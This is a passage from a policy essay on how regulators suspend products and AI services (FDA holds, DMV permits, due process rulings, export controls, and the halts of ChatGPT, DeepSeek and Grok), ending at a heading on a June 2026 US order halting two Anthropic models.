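The FDA's power to act quickly shrinks once it approves a drug. To suspend the approval of an ordinary drug immediately, the US health secretary has to find an "imminent hazard" to public health. This has almost never happened. The best-known case is the 1977 suspension of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. Instead, regulators usually ask the company to stop selling the drug. A request can work faster than a contested legal order, but the company can refuse it, and nobody has to write down the terms of return.

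There are good reasons to make it harder to suspend a marketed drug. The company has already shown that the benefits outweigh the known risks, and patients may have organised their lives around it. But trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect strikes one in 10,000 people, there is only about a 26% chance that even one case will appear in a trial where 3,000 people take the drug. If a million people then take it, about 100 will suffer that side effect. The FDA therefore has the least freedom to act when rare side effects start to appear.

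Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, was still experimental in June 2018, when the FDA put it on clinical hold for two months. In June 2023 it received accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a treatment on early evidence of benefit while gathering more evidence. In 2025 Sarepta's muscular dystrophy therapies, including Elevidys, caused three liver-related deaths, according to Fierce Biotech. The FDA's holds on Sarepta's treatments then set off what Inside Health Policy called a major controversy for the biologics centre.

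A clinical hold can stop trials of a company's treatments, but it doesn't stop doctors from prescribing one that the FDA has approved. The FDA can stop those prescriptions only with the company's agreement or through a separate action against the product's licence. So if an approved treatment and an experimental one cause the same kind of liver damage, the FDA can stop the experimental one far more easily, even though many more people may be receiving the approved one.

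### Whether a deployed AI model is more like a trial or a marketed drug

A newly released AI model resembles a drug in a trial because its developer is still finding out what it does. The developer tests the model before release, but users try things that testers didn't think of. The developer may also update the model, which makes evidence about the earlier version less useful.

People depend on a deployed AI model more as they do on a marketed drug than on one still in trials. Millions may use it, companies build it into their products, and its use has no planned end date. But its developer typically hasn't had to prove to a regulator that the benefits outweigh the risks. Marketed drugs are hard to suspend partly because their makers have proved this. AI developers can't make the same argument unless a legislature adopts one of the proposals for an FDA-style AI regulator, but their users'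 dependence is still a reason for caution about suspending a model.

A model release also lacks the safeguards of a drug trial. Trial patients give informed consent, and a doctor checks on them afterwards. The company starts with a few people and expands as it learns more. A drug typically reaches a million people after years of tests, whereas an AI model can reach that many within days, so the number of people exposed can be highest when the developer knows least about the model.

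The rule for patients already in a trial is harder to apply to AI. It works because the person who benefits from continuing a drug is also the person it might harm. An AI model can harm people who never use it, for instance by helping someone break into a hospital's computers. Closing the service only to new users would protect the people who already depend on it, but the existing users may include the attacker. A regulator would do better to separate users by what they do with the model. For example, a hospital could keep using it to summarise patient records while the developer turned off the features that help find weaknesses in other people's software.

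Many users could also switch to another model, much as a doctor moves a patient to a different drug. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can probably do this in minutes. A company that has tested its product with one model may need weeks to make sure a replacement is safe, and an overnight suspension could itself cause failures. The regulator could let such users keep using the suspended model for a limited period, with closer monitoring.

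A model with open weights is more like Intellia's treatment, which a hold couldn't undo in people who had already received it.

Dependence also grows with time. The day after a release, most users can go back to what they used before, so stopping the new model disrupts them relatively little. A year later, businesses may have rebuilt their work around it. Under the break-even rule, a regulator should therefore be willing to stop a new model on weaker evidence than it would need to stop an established one, if the possible harm is the same.

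## Giving the company a hearing before or after the stop

A regulator that stops products on weak evidence will sometimes stop a safe one, and the company may be able to prove that it is safe. Hearing the company before the stop leaves the public at risk while the two sides argue, whereas hearing it afterward makes the company bear the cost of the stop, perhaps for a defect that doesn't exist.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits immediately and offered a hearing afterwards. When it accused Tesla of misleading car buyers, it held the hearing first, took two years to reach a decision, and did not impose a suspension.

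The US Constitution sets the minimum protection for a company whose licence is suspended. The government may not take away someone's property without due process, and a licence counts as property if officials can withdraw it only for certain reasons. A company still waiting for its first permit usually has a much weaker claim. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider due process a negligible obstacle to a law requiring approval of AI models, but they advise regulators to spell out what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

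### What the courts weigh

The usual test comes from a dispute about disability benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had written to a man named Eldridge that he no longer seemed to be disabled, given their reasons and invited him to reply. They then stopped his payments. He argued that they owed him a hearing first. The court disagreed, after weighing three factors:

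- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure leads to a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards

Eldridge needed the money, but the court thought his need was less desperate than that of someone on welfare. Welfare recipients were the only group for whom it had required a full hearing before payments stopped. Doctors' written reports would settle most disability cases, so a hearing would add little. If Eldridge won later, he would get all the missed payments, and the court accepted this even though a final decision took more than a year.

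In an emergency suspension, the private interest at stake is mostly revenue. A company that wins its appeal usually can't recover lost revenue from the regulator, so in this respect a mistaken suspension is worse than a mistaken cut in benefits. A large company can generally survive a few weeks without one product, but a start-up with a single product may not, which gives it a stronger claim to a quick hearing.

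The risk of error depends on what is in dispute. The court in *Mathews* considered written evidence much less reliable when a decision depends on whether somebody is telling the truth. Flight data and crash videos are more like the medical reports in that case, since engineers can assess them without cross-examining anyone. Live testimony is more useful for deciding whether Cruise's staff had deliberately left out the dragging, but the DMV didn't need to decide that to find that the cars might be dangerous.

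Even without a hearing, a phone call to the company can be a safeguard. The company knows its product better than the regulator does, and may be able to point out that officials have misread a log or are looking at an old version of the software. The FDA's attempt to settle matters before ordering a clinical hold works partly as this kind of check.

In a real emergency, the government's interest in preventing injuries that could happen before a hearing ends will normally justify stopping first. The break-even rule gives the same answer and helps to show what the company is owed afterwards. Suppose again that a stop costs $2 million a day and that an unsafe product causes $40 million of harm a day. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the product is unsafe, and a hearing would take 30 days to settle the question.

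Cost of stopping first = $2 million × 30 = $60 million

Expected harm if the hearing comes first = 20% × $40 million × 30 = $240 million

Stopping first is clearly better, and would still be if the hearing took 90 days, because the delay multiplies both figures equally. But the product has an 80% chance of being safe, so the company needlessly loses an expected $1.6 million for each day it waits for the hearing. A regulator allowed to act on weak evidence will stop more safe products, so it should have to offer a faster hearing than one that needs strong evidence.

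### How soon the hearing must follow

On 22 June 1976 a harness racehorse called Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York. A test found a drug in its urine, and the state suspended its trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days. He said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported his claim. State law entitled him to a hearing but set no date for it, and officials could take another 30 days after the hearing to decide, so he could easily have served the whole suspension before they ruled.

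In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend Barchi before giving him a hearing. The state needed only probable cause, that is, reasonable grounds to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi had at least been negligent. The testing official's word was enough for an interim suspension, even though nobody had yet challenged it at a hearing. But the state then owed Barchi a hearing that would begin and end "without appreciable delay", and its law didn't guarantee one. The Court couldn't see how the state benefited from delaying the hearing.

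Barchi had no formal hearing before his suspension, but he had 16 days and more than one chance to give investigators his side. The court mentioned this when it found the procedure before the suspension adequate. A regulator that gives a company no chance to respond before a stop therefore has a slightly weaker case than New York had.

Courts allow a longer wait when a mistake is unlikely. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of an Iowa bank president whom a federal bank regulator had suspended after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The law required a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within another 60. The justices unanimously accepted this wait of up to 90 days after considering how much the delay would hurt him, why the government needed it, and how likely it was that the suspension was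 a mistake.

An independent body, the grand jury, had already found probable cause, and this mattered a great deal. The indictment had also hurt Mallen's reputation already, so the suspension probably did little further damage. The court even thought a slower decision might help him, since officials who were rushed and still in doubt would tend to leave the suspension in place.

*Mallen* does not allow every regulator 90 days. When the DMV suspends a robotaxi permit, no grand jury has looked at the evidence, and the same officials find the danger and order the stop. The public may first learn of the problem from an announcement that the company's product is an imminent hazard, which can do a lot of new damage to the company's reputation. But a technical investigation can take longer than a decision about one banker, and a company may need weeks to prepare a useful answer.

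The problem in Barchi was that the full penalty could be served before the hearing. That problem doesn't arise in the same way when a suspension has no end date. But a company can run out of money while it waits for a hearing, and winning would then come too late to help.

The bank regulator issued its order 41 days after the indictment. A lower court rejected Mallen's argument that he should have had a hearing before the suspension, and he didn't repeat it before the Supreme Court, so the justices didn't discuss whether 41 days was long enough to hear him first. A company might well argue that the regulator had time to hear it before acting. The DMV had the full video of the Cruise accident for 11 days before it acted. That was too little time for a trial-like hearing but enough for a written reply.

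### The warning that licence holders normally get

Under section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, as the National Archives reproduces it, an agency must normally give the holder of a federal licence written notice of the facts that might justify a suspension. It must then give the holder an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance" before proceedings begin. The company can therefore avoid a suspension by showing that the agency is wrong or by fixing the problem.

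A company that wilfully broke the rules doesn't get this second chance, presumably because it already knew it was breaking them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has copied both this exception and the one for public health, interest or safety into its own regulations on radioactive materials.

"Public interest" covers so many cases that the safety exception could leave the rule with little effect if courts accepted every agency's claim to need it. An agency that has known about a problem for six months will find it harder to justify using the exception. Even when the exception applies, the agency can skip only the warning and the chance to comply, and must still provide the hearing that the Constitution requires afterwards.

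Section 558(c) binds federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to California's DMV. But the DMV ordinarily gives 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit, which serves a similar purpose.

### Where a stopped company can appeal

The FAA's emergency orders have the tightest deadlines. An appeal to the NTSB normally puts a certificate suspension on hold, but if the FAA declares an emergency, the suspension takes effect at once. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency, and the board has five days to answer. If it finds no emergency, the certificate is restored while the appeal continues. The board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, and the losing side can then take the case to federal court.

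This separates the question of whether the danger is too urgent to wait, which an outsider can answer in days, from the slower question of whether the FAA has its facts right. But it applies only to orders against certificates. In 2019 the FAA grounded the 737 MAX without acting against Boeing's certificate, so the way to challenge the order was to petition a federal appeals court, which has no deadline for its decision. A regulator's choice of legal instrument can therefore determine how quickly anyone reviews its decision.

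The California DMV's order suspending Cruise's driverless testing permit gave the company 60 days to request a hearing before the DMV's director or a representative, but set no deadline for holding it. New York lost in *Barchi* over a similar open-ended promise, although a suspended company that never asks for a hearing has weak grounds to complain about delay.

A company can appeal an FDA clinical hold to the official above the one who ordered it, and then further up the hierarchy. The agency aims to answer each appeal within 30 days. The officials who hear appeals understand the science, but they work for the same agency and consider only evidence already seen by the division that ordered the hold. A company with new data has to go back to that division, and one that wants a decision from outside the agency has to go to court. Most companies probably conclude that answering the hold letter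 is quicker than contesting the hold, and they may not want to antagonise an agency whose approval they will need later.

Unlike *Barchi*, EU law normally requires a hearing before the stop. Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance (the checking of products already on sale) gives a company at least ten working days to be heard before an authority orders a measure against it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. In either case, it must give exact reasons and tell the company how to appeal under national law. The AI Act extends these rights to developers of general-purpose AI models.

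Chinese law formally offers more review than the robotaxi freeze might suggest. A company has 60 days after learning of a decision to request administrative reconsideration, usually from the government above the agency that made it. The reviewing body normally has 60 days to decide and can take 30 more. The company can also sue, generally within six months. Neither step pauses the order unless the authorities or the court agree. A company can demand a hearing before an agency punishes it by revoking its permit or closing its business, but a temporary safety stop may not count as a punishment.

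The freeze would have been hard to challenge by any of these routes. Chinese courts hear complaints about particular decisions and don't directly review orders that apply to everyone. Pony AI, for example, would have had to apply for a permit and then challenge the refusal or the lack of an answer. Without a published order, it would also have struggled to prove why its application failed.

| Type of stop | Time to challenge it | Time to decide |
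|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order against a certificate | 48 hours to dispute the emergency | 5 days on the emergency, 60 on the appeal |
| FAA order grounding a type but leaving its certificate | 60 days to go to court | No fixed limit |
| California driverless testing permit (Cruise) | 60 days to request a hearing | None given in the order |
| FDA clinical hold | No fixed limit | 30-day target at each level |
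| EU market surveillance measure | At least 10 working days to respond beforehand, unless urgent | Prompt review if the authority acted first |
| Chinese administrative decision | 60 days for reconsideration, or usually 6 months to sue | 60 to 90 days for reconsideration |

Companies mostly face firmer deadlines than the people who judge them. Only the FAA's emergency procedure gives an outside body a deadline short enough to spare a company most of the cost of a mistaken stop.

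### Tesla and the slow route

The DMV began investigating Tesla in 2021 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both names referred to driver-assistance features that still require the driver to supervise the car. In November 2023 the DMV filed accusations, the formal charges that open a licence case, against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. Tesla tried and failed to get an administrative judge to dismiss them, as CBT News' *Tesla fails to dismiss California DMV claims of misleading self-driving marketing* reported.

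The hearing lasted five days in July 2025. In a proposed decision on 20 November, the judge found Tesla's marketing misleading and ordered 30-day suspensions of its manufacturing and dealer licences. The DMV, which had the final say, announced on 16 December that it accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, so Tesla's factory was no longer at risk. The company had 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days.

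Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the accusations. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend either licence.

Tesla had sued four days earlier to overturn the finding. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* (2026), Tesla argued that the DMV had never proved customers were confused and had known about the "Autopilot" name since 2014. The first argument looks weak, because a poll Tesla had presented at the hearing found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused. But Tesla still had a reason to fight after the threat of suspension had gone, because plaintiffs in crash cases could use an official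 finding of false advertising against it.

Holding the hearing first made sense in Tesla's case. The proposed suspensions were penalties of fixed length, like Barchi's, and if Tesla had won a hearing held afterward, nobody could have given it back a lost month of production. Closing a car factory is also an expensive way to correct a misleading name. And the hearing produced evidence, including Tesla's poll, that the DMV might not have obtained on its own.

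A two-year wait is still hard to defend. The hearing took a week, and if the names led some drivers to pay less attention, people were at risk throughout the wait. The DMV could have held the hearing within a few months. It could also have given Tesla the 60-day deadline much earlier, since that seems to have done more to change the marketing than the prospect of a distant ruling.

### Why export orders get less review

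Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department administers them, and its decisions are largely free of the procedures that other federal agencies must follow. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts work under the export control law from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act.

That list includes most of the provisions a stopped company would rely on. Section 558 provides the warning and the chance to comply. Sections 701 to 706 let people harmed by an agency sue it, and let courts pause its orders or overturn arbitrary ones. An exporter can still appeal to a senior Commerce Department official within 45 days, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal, and the official has no fixed deadline to decide.

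The statute makes an exception for civil penalties, which still require notice and a formal hearing. The previous export law gave companies similar protection, which the National Academies describe as a hearing before an administrative law judge, a decision by the commerce secretary within 30 days and an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. It is rather odd that a company accused of breaking an export rule gets a hearing before it pays a fine, while one that has broken no rule can lose its foreign customers without a hearing.

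One reason for this is that an export decision may depend on intelligence the government can't show the company, or on negotiations with another country. Another is that a court can't bring technology back once it has gone abroad. These reasons apply more to a shipment of missile parts than to a product defect, where the company usually has the best evidence and the government has less to keep secret.

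The State Department tried to widen the exemption in March 2025 by declaring that all federal efforts to control international trade are a "foreign affairs function", a category that the Administrative Procedure Act excuses from some of its requirements. Trade lawyers told Export Compliance Daily that courts would decide whether this was right (*Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*, 2025). Courts have much less freedom to disregard section 4821, because Congress wrote it.

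A company can still argue that an official exceeded the export law or violated the Constitution, but both arguments are hard to win. Courts overturn a decision as beyond an agency's powers only when the error is extreme, and the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. A company might have a stronger case if an export order also shut down its business at home, since it could then claim to have lost more than foreign trade.

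The company's customers would have a harder time claiming a right to a hearing, which matters for cases like the customer lawsuit over the June 2026 order. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's approval, even though they might have to move. The Court reasoned that the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly.

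A developer could also go to court on free speech grounds. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software, and a federal district court agreed that software could be protected speech. Mark and Scher note that the case left no binding precedent. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so the argument may not help a developer whose weights the government wants to keep in the country.

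## Stopping an AI service that holds no licence

Chatbots generally have no permit for a regulator to withdraw, but since 2023 at least five governments have stopped or restricted them using laws on personal data and obscene content. The law each government used largely determined what it had to prove and what it could demand before the service returned. The European Union and China now also have legal powers specific to AI.

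### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a data breach at OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT affected users' personal data and chat queries. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante used Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The article doesn't mention AI, but a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so in practice the order stopped the service there.

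The breach helped prompt the investigation, but none of the Garante's four findings was about it. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the Garante found that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about people, and didn't check users' ages. These problems had presumably existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. The Garante could establish most of them by reading OpenAI's website, and it didn't have to show that anyone had been hurt.

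The Garante's president issued the order alone as an urgent matter, and the board ratified it nine days later. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to respond. OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself and, according to Telangana Today, refunded everyone in Italy who had bought a subscription in March.

OpenAI's managers spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and six days later the company had its terms. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before the service could return:

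- publish a notice explaining how it trains on people's data
- let people object to this, even if they have never used ChatGPT
- let people correct false statements about themselves, or have their data deleted if correction is technically impossible
- show users the notice when they sign up or first return
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training
- let users object to training on their chats, if it claimed a legitimate interest in doing so
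- ask users their age and turn away those who say they are under 18

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order and two days before the deadline, as Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*. OpenAI could meet the conditions this quickly because they mostly required web pages and forms and did not require retraining the model. A privacy regulator would find it much harder to set terms for a model that helps people break into computers, because that danger has little to do with how the developer handles personal data.

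The other two conditions had deadlines after ChatGPT's expected return. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May. The Garante later accused OpenAI of never running the campaign and included this among the violations for which it fined the company €15 million in November 2024. A court has since annulled the fine on other grounds. Once ChatGPT was back, the Garante had lost most of its leverage. It had reserved the right to stop the service again, but doing so over a missing information campaign would have been hard to justify.

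### What the block did to users

Some Italian users had already built the tool into their work when they lost access to it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France, using the public activity of more than 8,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after losing access, then recovered.

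That headline figure is uncertain and covers only releases, the finished versions of software that developers publish, by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day about 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the block cut this by about 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a 10% fall to a 90% fall. The study found no significant drop in three other measures of activity, or among developers with no listed organisation. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated a much smaller immediate loss of productivity, 8.7%.

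Some people got around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country by routing their traffic through it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs rose, as did the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. They suggest that developers lost time looking for a way around the block, which would explain why output recovered while the block was still in force. *Beyond Code* reports that VPN searches returned to normal once ChatGPT was available again, but search data can't show how many people got around the block.

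Italians who bypassed the block mainly put their own data at risk. When the danger is misuse, bypassing matters more, because people intent on misuse have the strongest reason to find a way in. The break-even rule shows how much. In the earlier example, a stop cost $2 million a day, an unsafe product caused $40 million of harm a day, and stopping was worthwhile above a 5% probability of danger. Suppose a block keeps out 90% of ordinary use but only half of the harmful use:

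p > (0.9 × $2 million) / (0.5 × $40 million) = 9%

A leaky block therefore needs stronger evidence than a complete one.

### DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, saw its chatbot spread around the world in January 2025. On 31 January, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to the company to ask how it handled personal data, and began its own analysis of the service. The Commission confirmed shortcomings in the privacy policy and in how the app communicated with third parties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that investigators had found the app silently contacting servers of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

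The commission expected repairs to take a long time, so it recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service first. DeepSeek agreed, and on 15 February its apps disappeared from Apple's and Google's Korean stores, the Associated Press reported (2025). The pause was legally voluntary and had little effect, because people who already had the app could keep using it and anyone could still use the website. The commission only urged users not to enter personal information, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025).

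The data leaving the country belonged to DeepSeek's existing users. The halt slowed the problem's growth, much as China's permit freeze limited the number of robotaxis, but existing users had only a warning to protect them.

On 24 April the commission published its findings and recommended that DeepSeek delete the user prompts it had transferred to Volcano, a ByteDance cloud business. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within 10 days, they would count as an official correction order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). But an official also said DeepSeek could decide when to resume downloads. The Asia Business Daily reported that DeepSeek resumed them four days later, having accepted only some of the recommendations. The commission didn't close the case until 27 November, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025), a database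 of digital regulation.

Italy formally went further. The Garante sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, that EU privacy law didn't apply to it and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante banned it from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* records that the website still worked that day for people who had already registered.

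The order called this limit "definitive", though the investigation had only just begun, and set no terms for lifting it. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante had given OpenAI such terms within two weeks, probably because OpenAI offered to cooperate, whereas DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it.

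### Grok in Southeast Asia

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In early January 2026, people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). The government relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation that forbids online services from carrying or facilitating prohibited content.

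Malaysia's communications regulator wrote to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January, demanding safeguards against images that might break Malaysian law. That law includes section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which covers obscene content online (TechNode Global, 2026). The companies' safeguards relied largely on users reporting images after Grok made them, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Malaysia restricted access to Grok on 11 January. The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January and restored access later that month.

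The regulators could act within days partly because the evidence was public. California's DMV had needed Cruise to hand over the end of a video, but people were posting Grok's images where anyone could see them.

Malaysia had promised to keep the restriction until effective safeguards were in place (Yusof, 2026, *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*). It lifted the restriction on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives. In its announcement, the regulator cited X's own confirmation that the measures were in place (Bernama, 2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February based on a written commitment from X. Alexander Sabar of the communications ministry called this "conditional normalization" (Antara). X told the ministry that it had restricted some features (Republic World, 2026), and an official said the ministry would keep verifying the measures (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

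A regulator can check this kind of repair more easily than an aircraft's flight controls, because its staff can ask the chatbot for a forbidden image of a consenting adult and see whether it produces one. They have to ask many times, though. If a safeguard fails once in 100 attempts on average, they have only a 63% chance of seeing it fail in 100 tests, and a 95% chance in 300.

The table compares the best-documented cases.

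| Stop | Legal basis | Time to act | Terms of return | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | EU privacy law | 10 days after the breach | Seven changes before return, two afterwards | 29 days |
| DeepSeek, Italy | EU privacy law | 2 days after the first questions | None in the order | Still banned in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek downloads, South Korea | Recommendation under privacy law | 15 days after the first inquiry | Compliance, as judged by DeepSeek | 72 days |
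| Grok, Indonesia | Rules on prohibited online content | 3 days after the ministry's first recorded step | Written commitment and continued checks | 22 days |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications law | 8 days after the first notice | Effective safeguards | 12 days |

The first step recorded for Indonesia comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* (2026).

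### The EU's powers over AI

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, its term for products such as chatbots or programs that sort job applications. National authorities supervise most systems, and the European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office.

Under Article 79, a national authority that suspects a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights first evaluates whether the system complies with the act. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country, and must tell the Commission and the other member states.

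The other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and every member state must take appropriate action against the system. If somebody objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the original notification to decide. Its decision either extends the restriction across the EU or requires the first country to lift it. For AI practices that the act prohibits, the periods are 30 days to object and 60 days to decide. Under this procedure, the Commission would rule on disagreements like those over the 737 MAX in March 2019, though possibly only after six months.

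A national authority can seldom use Article 79 against an ordinary chatbot. The article requires a breach of the act, and most of the act's safety duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Authorities can also take action against some dangerous systems that comply with the act, but only high-risk ones. If the same company built both the chatbot and the model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, the AI Office has the supervisory powers instead.

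Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a model's provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any promises the provider offers. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models) only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article sets no such threshold for withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

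Article 93 calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article has no emergency procedure or deadlines, and it doesn't explain how the Commission would stop a provider that paid the fine and carried on.

The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, although providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their duties. The amendments to the act mostly concern systems, not models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws regulate. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026 that changes how the act applies to industrial AI in particular, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026).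 The Commission's proposal did not change Article 93, but postponing a duty also postpones the date from which a national authority can stop a system for breaching it.

### China's rules for generative AI

China's interim measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter to the authorities. Under Article 21, officials apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws provide none, officials can issue a warning and order a correction, and if the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. An earlier draft also allowed them to terminate a service, but that power was dropped from the final text.

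The measures set no maximum length for a suspension and no terms for reinstatement. In one documented case from 2024, the internet office of Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, found that an AI writing website had generated prohibited content. It ordered the site to improve its content checks and suspended the site's writing feature for 15 days. Like the FAA's fixed-length suspensions, this suspension was more a punishment than a safety precaution.

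Before launch, Chinese regulators also require a service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Many Chinese chatbots therefore hold something close to a licence.

### When the provider is abroad

A state has most control over a foreign chatbot when the provider wants to do business there. OpenAI itself blocked access from Italy because it had paying customers in Europe and reason to expect fines if it refused. DeepSeek told the Garante that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, so the threat of losing that market gave it little reason to change.

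If the provider does not help, a regulator can turn to the companies that connect the provider to its users. In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it unlawfully transferred users' data to China. Apple and Google then had to review the report promptly, but they could decide to keep the app. Even if an app is removed from a store, users can still reach the service's website. Blocking the website requires internet providers to act, and Article 20 of China's measures provides for this. When a foreign service breaks the rules, the national internet regulator tells the relevant bodies to take "technical measures" against it.

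A local office makes enforcement easier. X has its European base in Ireland, and in August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month. To give regulators a similar local point of contact, the AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU.

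But a company's office in one EU country can weaken the power of authorities in the others. The GDPR generally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when the Garante stopped ChatGPT, but the Irish regulator recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one in February 2024, nine months before the Garante fined the company. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the case should have moved to Ireland. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were already over. The court replied that a case could move to another authority until the final decision, and that otherwise judges would have to examine the violations before knowing who had authority over them.

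*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, argues that the decision may leave nobody able to punish such violations, because Ireland had no connection to them when they happened. If DeepSeek opened an EU office just before a fine, the same reasoning would end every pending national case against it. This is a serious problem for fines, which punish past violations, but less so for suspensions, because the lead authority can stop a service that is still breaking the law. The court also noted that Article 66 of the GDPR lets other national authorities take urgent temporary measures. These can last up to three months, longer than Italy's 29-day block on ChatGPT.

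Even a perfectly enforced national block stops only what people inside the country do with the service. Malaysia could keep its residents from using Grok, but someone in another country could still use it to make a sexual image of a Malaysian woman and post it on X, which remained open in Malaysia. Italy's ban on DeepSeek's service could not stop another company from hosting the model, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. But the government of the country where a developer has its staff and servers can order the developer to switch off a hosted model for users everywhere.

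## The United States halts two frontier models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June, 18 days later.

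Commerce didn't announce the order or release its evidence at the time. Much of the public record therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the order look unnecessary.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

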